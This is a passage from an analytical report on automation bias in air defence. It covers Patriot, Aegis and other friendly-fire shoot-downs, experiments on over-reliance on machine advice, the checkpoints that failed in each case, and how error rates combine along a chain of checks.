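| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost them about 6 on the others. If a mistake on one of those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the students would have done better without the aid. In air defence the ratio could be far higher, so a machine can improve a crew's average performance and still make a disaster more likely.

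The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They relied on it too much even though they didn't think it was infallible. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made clearly more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had stopped looking.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and also traced complacency to attention. Operators become complacent when other tasks compete for the attention they need to watch the machine. This affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

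In another experiment, Skitka found that pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. She tested 48 of each, and the second student in a pair helped to watch the instruments while doing arithmetic. The result is discouraging for a Patriot control station, where the second crew member looks at much the same data as the first. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped a little. Students who heard the explanation followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report.

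Mosier, Skitka, Heers and other colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that the pilots made errors too, although one might expect professionals to do better than psychology students, who have little reason to care about imaginary gauges. Some pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that had not happened. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps they were more careful to begin with.

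### Soldiers, civilians and doctors who check AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a task much closer to air defence. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of ten aircraft, for ten or seven seconds each. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

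People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it and recognise its limits as they learn more.

However, changing one's answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people got an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five right. This is hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

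Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured actual errors. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians among the earlier respondents who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

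The researchers think military and AI training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft in practice, with 77 per cent right against 52, but the gap in errors remained after adjusting for this statistically. More encouragingly, the cadets took the adviser's record into account, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

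Medical experts show a similar rate of error. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7 per cent.

Skitka's students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, while cadets and pathologists followed fewer than one in ten. One likely reason is that the cadets and pathologists had formed their own opinion before they saw the advice. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that making people decide first reduces over-reliance. The students were not made to decide first, and they also had a joystick to attend to. A Patriot crew's position is more like theirs, because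 the computer's label is usually the first thing the crew learns about a track.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An operator who has to open another tab to see a target's speed also has to do a little extra work to catch a mistake.

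The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found a bias towards following the machine's advice and four that did not. All four tested experts doing tasks from their own work, and most studies of this kind that did find a bias found a weaker one. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers with little reason to be careful. A trained crew may therefore follow wrong advice less often than Skitka's students did.

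### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Official boards had already examined what each operator did, so Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where friendly fire accidents were almost inevitable. Hawley led the resulting study, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

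The causal model that Hawley and colleagues drew up begins long before the war:

1. Designers automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest. They paid little attention to what "the rest" included or whether people could do it.
2. Tests revealed that the computer misclassified tracks, but this did not find its way into operators' training or procedures.
3. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".
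4. Crews trained by repeating routines, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the key seats at both battery and battalion.
5. In Iraq, crews followed the system's recommendations when they should have questioned them.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. According to Hawley, crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment. A soldier who completed the routine correctly counted as ready for combat. But the routine was based on the assumption that the computer had identified the track correctly, so repeating it gave soldiers no practice in deciding whether to trust the identification.

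The change in the crew's job was easy to overlook because it happened over about 20 years. Each upgrade added a little automation, and none seemed to require an entirely different kind of operator. After 1991 the Army even reduced the crews' training and experience. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one, even if a person sits at the console.

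The operators had therefore mostly done what the Army had taught them and rewarded them for. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that if an organisation tells people in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with an individual's automation bias. Skitka's students relied on the aid although they had been told that the gauges were more accurate, whereas Patriot crews had been told to trust the system. Warning individual operators about automation bias would not have solved the Army's problem, because they would still have been under instructions to trust the system.

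Alberdi and colleagues argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a fault in the user's attitude. The usual remedies for such a fault are training or new procedures, but these do not address every cause of over-reliance. For example, training would not have given Patriot crews a display that showed how doubtful a classification was.

Hawley also blames the Army's human-factors specialists, his own profession. For two decades they concentrated on things like controls, displays and symbols. When operators made mistakes in tests, people involved in the programme tended to call them isolated training problems that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed. The specialists never mentioned the Vincennes incident in their assessments of Patriot, although it raised many of the same issues.

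The model plausibly explains how the mistakes became likely, but it cannot show how much each step contributed, because there was no comparison group of experienced, better-trained Patriot crews using the same software in the same war. It also does not establish whether a more sceptical crew would have saved the Tornado, since crews need time as well as training to question the system.

### Ten seconds, one minute or four minutes

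In ten seconds, an operator can read a track's label, speed and height and perhaps send one IFF query. The computer has already used most of this information. The operator might catch a gross error, such as a "missile" flying at the speed of an aircraft, but has no time to ask anyone else.

In a minute, a crew can look at the flight path so far, call battalion headquarters and get a short answer, if the link works and someone there is free. The crew can also watch where the track goes next. At 500 miles per hour an aircraft covers about eight miles in a minute, and if it is coming in to land it will probably have turned or slowed.

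In four minutes, a crew could consult people with different information, such as an air traffic controller, the crew of a radar aircraft or whoever holds the flight schedule. But having time does not guarantee a good check. By the Navy's count, Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, yet the officer advising him never looked at the console that showed the aircraft's correct altitude.

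These are rough estimates, and the crew has less time against a real ballistic missile. The shorter-range Iraqi missiles were in the air for only three to four minutes, though Bertuccelli gives six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein. Detection, launch preparations and the interceptor's flight take up part of that time. So when the system labels a target as a missile, the crew is under pressure to act before it can get the outside information that would best check the label.

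Rosbach and colleagues point out that some earlier studies found people rely more on a machine under time pressure, while others found they rely less. In their own experiment, a time limit did not make pathologists accept wrong AI advice more often. It did make them give the AI's number more weight in their final estimates, and their errors were larger. Errors in choosing between "aircraft" and "missile" do not vary in size, so the result does not carry over neatly to air defence.

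Long quiet periods make a sudden decision harder. Hawley describes sustained monitoring as hard and stressful mental work that people do badly when nothing happens for hours. Operators also lose track of the situation, so when an alarm comes they have to work out what else is in the air, which links are working and what the system is about to do before they can judge the new track. If catching up takes 20 seconds out of a minute (an invented figure), only 40 seconds are left for checking.

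Months of correct labels give operators good reason to trust a machine, but also get them out of the habit of checking it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Vane's description does not fit every case. The battery that shot down the Tornado was watching up to 50 tracks and had engaged a missile the day before, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle. Skitka's students had something to respond to every 40 seconds on average. The crews' problem was probably too many demands on their attention, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency. Giving operators more to do would not necessarily make them better at supervising the machine.

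### What the Navy learned after the Vincennes

The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme grew out of the loss of Flight 655. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how experienced naval officers performed in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

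The officers made mistakes similar to those described in the Vincennes inquiry. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole exercise, whatever they learned later. They made these mistakes in simulations, without being under fire, so the crew of the Vincennes need not have been unusually aggressive or incompetent to make them too.

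An earlier analysis of how captains and their tactical officers work helps to explain why a first impression lasts. In about 87 per cent of the exchanges by which they assessed a situation, they compared events with ones they had seen before, and in only 12 per cent they built a new explanation to fit the facts. They then nearly always chose a response by recognising which rule applied. This is fast and usually works, but an airliner that resembles an attacking fighter will trigger the response to a fighter.

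Morrison and colleagues designed a display to help with these weaknesses and deliberately left the decisions to the officers. It plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so the officers didn't have to remember them, and an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions it required. For Flight 655, this panel could have shown the airliner's climb and its civilian IFF code alongside the F-14 label.

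The researchers tested an earlier version of the display on eight expert teams. Each team worked through two scenarios with it and two without, in a balanced order. With the display, teams needed fewer conversations to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant.

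The test included only eight teams and could not show which parts of the display helped. Its main results also provide little evidence about mistaken shots. Teams that defend themselves more actively might also fire at more friendly aircraft, unless the better picture helps them tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Still, the study suggests that designers can leave people more time for judgement by reducing how much they have to remember and ask.

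### When too little trust is the danger

Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but does not want to abolish it. In a saturation attack, where many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking each one could let some through.

Suppose ten missiles with a flight time of four minutes are launched together. By Bertuccelli's figures, detection takes about 20 seconds and preparing the last launch another 20, which leaves 200 seconds minus the interceptor's flight time. A crew that spends a minute on each track can check three at most before the missiles land. At ten seconds each, it could check all ten, but such short checks would be worth little. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation often works best for rigid tasks where the system seldom fails. A mass missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby is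 fairly close to such a task.

Even with a single track, a crew may be right to fire when it has serious doubts. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a missile, *M* the expected deaths if the crew ignores a real one, and *F* the deaths if it shoots down a friendly aircraft. If the crew must decide immediately, and the interceptor always hits, firing costs fewer lives when

p > F / (F + M)

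Bertuccelli suggests that a mistaken shot would kill fewer than ten people and a missed missile would kill thousands. With *F* at 10 and *M* at 1,000, the threshold for firing is about a 1 per cent chance that the track is hostile, so the crew should fire even at a track that is 98 per cent likely to be friendly. This may help explain why crews kept using automatic mode although they knew about false tracks, which Bertuccelli finds somewhat puzzling.

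But the answer depends heavily on how many lives are at risk on each side. If a missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft is a two-seat jet, the threshold rises to 9 per cent. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, it is about 94 per cent. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A crew with 30 seconds to spare can often do better by gathering more evidence.

Distrust can also become official policy. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot units fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for permission, so this effectively removed Patriot from combat, in Hawley's view, though luckily there were no more missiles for it to stop.

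The experimental evidence that people trust AI too little is less clear than it looks. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far above the rates at which they followed wrong advice. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI had contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets judged five aircraft each in the easier rounds and got AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials with advice, close to the published total of 516. The civilian total fits the same pattern. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person. If it does, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer was counted as rejecting good advice. Some people surely did discount the AI, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how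 many.

Some further evidence comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomised trials published in 2025 and 2026 in which doctors working with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This could be because the doctors sometimes overruled good advice, although they may also have used the AI badly in other ways.

Whether people trust a machine too much or too little depends largely on how it has failed in the past. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid, whereas a consistently accurate aid encourages them to stop checking it. In a day, Echo Battery went from firing at one supposed missile to ignoring fifteen.

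How much a crew should trust the machine also depends on what is in the sky. When many missiles are coming and friendly aircraft are elsewhere, a missile label is probably correct and delay is dangerous. In Iraq in 2003 there were few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so the same label deserved much more suspicion. Hawley therefore argues that crews must learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when they need to look more closely. The hardest case is a missile raid that arrives while friendly jets are returning to base. The crew can't then adopt a general rule of trust or suspicion, and needs evidence about each track that it can read in a few seconds and that is independent of the computer's classification.

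## Which checkpoints caught errors, and what the reforms changed

In each of the five shoot-downs, at least one check took place after the aircraft was misidentified and before the missile hit it. Depending on the case, the checks included an IFF query, a review by the operators, confirmation from headquarters, a second look before launch, an order to abort the missile in flight, or a warning from somebody outside the crew. The missiles destroyed all five aircraft anyway. Some of the people making these checks didn't use the correct information they had, and others never had it.

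### Six checkpoints in five shoot-downs

In this table, "failed" means someone had evidence against the label, or could have got it in time, but the launch went ahead. "No chance" means the check existed but could not have exposed the error with the information or time available. "None" means public accounts mention no such check.

| Checkpoint | Flight 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 752, 2020 | F/A-18, 2024 |
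|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Failed: Aegis had the civilian reply, but a supervisor reported a military one | No chance: dead transponder, no Mode 1 codes | Unclear: no published result | Unclear whether the crew queried the working transponder | No chance: the cruiser's faulty equipment lost or delayed replies |
| Operator review | Failed: the senior adviser did not look at the console with the correct height | Unclear: waiting would probably have helped, but accounts of the time available conflict | Unclear: a speed check could expose a mislabelled jet but not a ghost | Unclear: direction wrong, speed and height right | Failed: an operator reportedly recognised the jet but did not speak up |
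| Headquarters confirmation | No chance: superiors apparently relied on the ship's own report | None: self-defence needed no approval | No chance: headquarters had only other units' tracks | No chance: the call did not get through, and the operator fired anyway | Failed: the battle watch captain could order a stop but waited almost five minutes |
| Second look | Failed: the captain held fire, then acted on a false report of a descent | None | No chance: the order to ready the launchers fired the missiles | None | No chance: an automatic lock reportedly worked only if an IFF reply arrived |
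| Abort in flight | None | No chance: the crew had no new reason to doubt the label | No chance: less than ten seconds | None | Unclear: the second missile missed, probably because it ran out of energy |
| Outside warning | Failed: some of USS Sides's crew recognised the airliner, but no known warning reached the Vincennes | None in time | No chance: the pilot's radio call came after the launch | None | Failed: calls to stop came after the first launch and brought no prompt order |

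All seven failures happened on or around the two Navy cruisers. This is partly because a cruiser has more sensors, data links and people than a missile battery, so the correct answer is more likely to be available aboard or nearby. The battery that shot down the Tornado had one radar and a radio relay through its neighbour.

The other reason is that the Navy published more. Five of the six "unclear" entries belong to the land-based units, and fuller records could show that some of these were failures. For instance, if the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and fired after ten seconds, operator review failed there too.

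A check that had the information to catch an error but missed it might need a better display or somebody willing to interrupt the captain. A check that lacked the information needs a new source, and telling the crew to be more careful would not help. In April 2003, the battalion headquarters could not have learned anything from its tracks that the batteries did not already know. A reviewer in the fraud pipeline who sees only the labelling agent's summary has the same problem.

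Confirmation from above, which sounds like the strongest of the six safeguards, depends on the people one level up having good information of their own. They clearly had it only in Tehran and the Red Sea, but the Iranian operator couldn't reach them and the Gettysburg did not have to ask.

No abort order is confirmed to have saved an aircraft in any of the five incidents. To use one, a crew has to learn something new in the seconds after launch, and the crews usually received no new information in that time.

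### When crews held their fire

A table made up only of shoot-downs leaves out every check that worked. The accounts of these five cases do mention a few occasions when people held their fire:

- In Kuwait before the 2003 invasion, a Raytheon employee warned soldiers not to fire at a false missile.
- On the night Lieutenant White died, Alpha Battery's officers checked the flight data and spared the second F/A-18.
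- The next day, Echo Battery's officers ignored fifteen supposed missiles.
- In December 2024, the Gettysburg targeted a third friendly aircraft and did not fire, for reasons the Navy has not explained.

Alpha Battery is the only reasonably clear example of a crew checking the system's label against other data before deciding. In Kuwait, an outsider who knew the equipment caught the error, while Echo's officers had stopped believing their screens. The accounts of all three 2003 episodes come from the same reporter, Riggs, who relied partly on unnamed sources.

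These cases are too few to support a success rate. Suppose they and the two shoot-downs were the only wrong labels on Patriot screens that spring. Crews then rejected 17 of 19 wrong labels (89 per cent) if each of Echo's fifteen tracks counts separately, or three of five (60 per cent) if the fifteen count as one decision. If crews also dismissed another 200 false tracks that nobody wrote about, the rate is about 99 per cent on either count.

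The shoot-downs show how human review can fail but not how often it does. Measuring that would require a log of every wrong label, including those that had no consequences. One officer in Kuwait wrote daily reports on false tracks, which would be an obvious place to start. An operational test could also supply the numbers, because the testers know what each track is.

### Asking the Air Force first

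Large Army air defence units such as Patriot work under the Air Force's operational control, so after White's death the Air Force could require them to ask permission for every shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

This reform addressed a weakness, since neither battery had evidence from outside the Patriot system. A controller responsible for the whole airspace could have known that the Tornado had clearance to land, or that two Navy jets were returning to the Kitty Hawk.

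It is unclear whether the new rule worked. Patriot units did not fire again during the war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, and there is no published case of a controller refusing a request to shoot at a friendly aircraft. It is also unclear how quickly the rule took effect. According to Riggs, Echo Battery still had authority to fire on its own the day after White's death, when it was out of contact with headquarters. Either the order had not reached the battery or the order made an exception for units that were cut off.

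The rule's downside is just as hard to measure, because all nine of Patriot's ballistic missile engagements came before the change. The Defense Science Board judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. If crews had needed permission in those first two weeks, some shots might have come too late.

By a rough calculation, the timing would have been tight. Against one of the shorter-range Iraqi missiles, Bertuccelli's estimates leave 140 to 200 seconds after detection and launch preparations. If the crew spent a minute checking the track, 80 to 140 seconds would remain for both the permission and the interceptor's flight. There might just be enough time if a controller answered in 20 seconds, but probably not if the request had to go by radio through a neighbouring battery. If several missiles came at once, crews would have to wait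 their turn for an answer.

Communication links between systems were also poor. The Defense Science Board wrote that people tended to assume air defence systems routinely shared data and matched their tracks, when the necessary communications were "simply not there". It described a Patriot battery on the battlefield as potentially "very much alone". The Tehran case later showed that a rule requiring permission depends on the connection to the person who gives it.

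A narrower rule, requiring permission only for shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles, could have saved the Tornado. Iraq reportedly fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems, so the rule would not have delayed any shot at a real threat in that war, though planners could not have been sure of this beforehand. It would not have saved White, because the computer had labelled that track a ballistic missile, the kind of target for which waiting is most dangerous.

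### The Fire Coordination Center and the test of 2006

The Army's own plan was to move the decision to fire to a Fire Coordination Center, which it designed for the battalion command post. The center was to take over this role from the battery's control station and the old battalion consoles. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army was implicitly accepting that two people in a van could no longer do the job.

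Hawley compared the new centre to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The comparison is only partly favourable, because Aegis cruiser crews shot down Flight 655 in 1988 and the F/A-18 in 2024. A larger team can draw on more information, but someone still has to notice which part matters. The new centre also had to prove that it could improve the crew's picture of the airspace without using up the few seconds available.

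In 2006 the Army ran an operational test of a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, that was supposed to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test and had watched the unit prepare for it since the autumn of 2005. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the performance objectives.

In the test, fratricides similar to those of 2003 happened again. So did the conditions that led to them, such as lost tracks, tracks the system matched wrongly and broken network connections. Hawley calls all this "all-too-frequent" but does not give figures or say how many wrong labels the crews caught.

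It is hard to tell whether the design or the training failed. Hawley had warned that poor preparation would undermine the test, because a badly trained crew can make a good design look bad. On that view, the result is weak evidence against the Fire Coordination Center. But the Army planned to give the upgrade to soldiers with similar training, so the test may have been a fair preview of how the whole system would perform in the field. The Army Evaluation Center, which assessed the results, concluded that the upgrade required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

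The Army's procedures made this easy to overlook. Test planners classed soldiers' performance as a matter of "supportability" rather than of how well the system worked, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Operators who are new to a function may not know what they are missing, so their answers can be falsely reassuring. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored the human problems the test had revealed.

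The same kind of accident happened in the test even though the Army had rewritten the software and reorganised the command post. No comparable unit took part with the old software and command post, so the test does not show whether the reforms helped.

### Training crews to doubt the label

The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley reported some improvement by 2017. Training now included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught soldiers to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. The Army had also added oversight of firing decisions. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted the system could be wrong.

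Querying the computer can show a crew that a jet has been mislabelled as a missile, but it helps little with a ghost track or a failed transponder, where the crew has to ask someone else.

Hawley found that training courses had not become substantially longer and that the Army still moved soldiers out of key jobs before they became really proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of later software, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not practised. The Army most needs its operators to intervene in such situations.

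Hawley also doubts the value of requiring automated weapons to remain under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and developers treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the console. Hawley recommends training people on hard cases that stretch their judgement, but doubts that even good training can make them reliable supervisors of a complex automated system. That claim is stronger than the Patriot cases can support, because there are few records of errors being caught.

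### Safe corridors and better IFF

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to fix Mode 4 but did not want aircraft to depend on it. The board estimated that some 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries created millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. Even a rate of one dangerous mistake per million observations would then have produced two or three mistakes.

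The board therefore also recommended safe return corridors. An aircraft's route is evidence of its identity that doesn't depend on its transponder, but it is not conclusive. The Tornado had followed the published procedures and Flight 655 was inside a civil airway when they were shot down.

RAF Tornado ZG710 passed its IFF check on the ground, but other radar units said afterwards that it had not replied once it was airborne. Checking IFF in flight addresses this gap. If somebody had told the crew about the missing replies, they could have used the procedures for returning without IFF. But the check has to happen close enough to the return to catch a late failure, and whoever makes it has to report a missing reply.

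The American armed forces also moved from Mode 4 to Mode 5, which has stronger encryption and can transmit an aircraft's position as well as its identity. Mode 5 was already in development when the Defense Science Board heard a briefing on it in February 2004. It can make a friendly aircraft's reply more trustworthy, but it does not help a crew that never sees the reply. In 2003 the weak point had been the aircraft's transponder, but on the Gettysburg it was the ship's interrogating equipment, and the crew never saw the aircraft's reply.

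### The losses of 2026

Friendly forces shot down three more American fighters, all F-15Es, over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), U.S. Central Command wrote that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. The war had destroyed four F-15Es by October, including these three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

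The term "air defenses" can cover fighter aircraft as well as missile batteries. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es. Another official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

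Other reporting gives this version some support. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a separate report, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that people familiar with the incident also believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, adds that experts who studied images of the incident thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. But the defence publisher Janes described the Journal's account as uncorroborated, and neither government's initial statement identified the Kuwaiti unit. The unnamed officials may also have drawn on the same preliminary report, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

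A Kuwaiti fighter pilot therefore most likely fired, though this is not an official finding. In September, Valduga wrote that public information still did not fully explain why the Kuwaitis had misidentified the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's October list cited only Central Command's original statement and gave no cause. None of these accounts establishes that automation contributed.

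Some commentators assigned blame before the cause was established. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the culprit by general consensus, although it mentioned the Journal's report about a fighter. AVweb later wrote that surface-based systems no longer seemed to be the main explanation. If a pilot did fire all three missiles, the episode may have little to do with Patriot's automation. Fighters also have computers, but nobody has published what the pilot saw on them.

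Even less is public about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another U.S. aircraft. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) calls this the American military's first public explanation. Central Command said that Iranian drone and missile threats against shipping and American forces had preceded the incident. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that a full investigation was under way.

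Central Command did not name the type of the other aircraft or say what had misled its crew. It has published nothing about whether an automated system suggested the target or whether anybody tried to stop the engagement. The Associated Press noted in *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) that Central Command also did not make clear whether a weapon had struck the F-16. Iranian officials had already said that another American aircraft hit the jet. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would in future use the term "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

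## How error rates combine along a chain

The inquiries traced how particular errors got past every check. How often this happens depends on how many friendly aircraft and real missiles are in the sky, how often each check misses an error, and whether the checks tend to miss the same errors. Nobody has published most of these rates, so worked examples must use invented figures, but they can still show which rates matter most.

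### Two losses in 41,000 flights or in 11 engagements

In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and about 60 Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

*Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a U.S. Air Force tally of April 2003, lists 41,404 sorties in 720 hours, or about 58 an hour. Patriot had a ballistic missile to stop only about once every 80 hours. The tally omits special operations flights and Army helicopters, so there was more friendly traffic than these figures suggest, but it includes about 9,000 tanker sorties, many of which may never have come near a Patriot battery.

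With this much traffic, even a very low error rate leads to deaths. Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. For a 95 per cent chance of shooting none down in the 30 days, it would have needed a rate of about one in 800,000.

From the same record, Hawley counted two fratricides in 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent. Both figures are correct. The risk to a pilot on each flight was roughly one in 20,000, whereas Hawley's figure is the share of engagements that destroyed a friendly aircraft.

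The 18 per cent rate depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged another 90 missiles and made no further mistakes, the rate would have been 2 per cent, but Patriot would have been just as dangerous to pilots. The sample is also only 11 engagements, and treating them as random draws gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The figure of one in 20,000 can also mislead, because it makes the danger look negligible. By the Air Force's count, Iraqi fire brought down six coalition helicopters and one aeroplane, an A-10 attack jet, so Patriot destroyed twice as many coalition aeroplanes as Iraqi forces did.

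### How many missile alarms are false

A crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how likely the symbol is to be wrong. This depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among all the objects the system sees. Let *N* be the number of friendly flights, *f* the share of them that the computer misclassifies as missiles, and *R* the number of real missiles. If the computer recognises every real missile,

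share of alarms that are false = (N × f) / (N × f + R)

Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it produces about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a missile symbol has a 69 per cent chance of being correct. An operator who knew only that the computer classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly might think the symbol almost certain to be right.

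| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms in 30 days | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |

The base rate is uncertain as well. The Air Force tally lists 19 Iraqi launches of surface-to-surface missiles, but the board counted only nine engagements, presumably because the other missiles were not heading for anything Patriot was defending. If all 19 had set off alarms, the share of false alarms in the middle row would fall to 18 per cent.

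An average over 30 days also hides large differences from hour to hour. If all nine missiles arrived in a single hour, among 58 friendly flights, more than 99.9 per cent of the alarms in that hour would be real, and every alarm in the other 719 hours would be false.

### Two checks that each catch 90 per cent

Checks remove some of the false alarms before anyone fires. With several checks in a row,

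errors left = errors at the start × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

Here m₁ is the share of errors that the first check misses, m₂ is the share of those missed errors that the second check also misses, and so on. The second check's record on errors in general is a poor guide to m₂, because m₂ covers only errors that the first check missed.

Suppose that each of two checks, on its own, catches 90 per cent of errors. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second check copies the first, m₂ is 1 and 10 per cent get through, as they would with the first check alone. If a war like that of 2003 produces 4.1 false alarms, independent checks would allow one mistaken launch in about 24 such wars, while a copied check would allow one in every two or three.

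Hawley says poorly trained crews in effect always accept the computer's classification. Operators who do this have an m₂ of 1, no matter how many of them there are.

A common-cause error is one fault that misleads several checks at once, and testing each check separately can fail to reveal it. Suppose that two checks both miss the 8 per cent of errors that come from a shared fault, and that each independently misses about 2 per cent of the rest. Each check catches about 90 per cent of errors, but together they let through just over 8 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent expected if all their misses were independent.

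The Tornado's failed transponder was a fault of this kind. An IFF query was a useful check on most aircraft, but here it only got the same lack of reply that the computer had already taken into account, so m₂ was close to 1.

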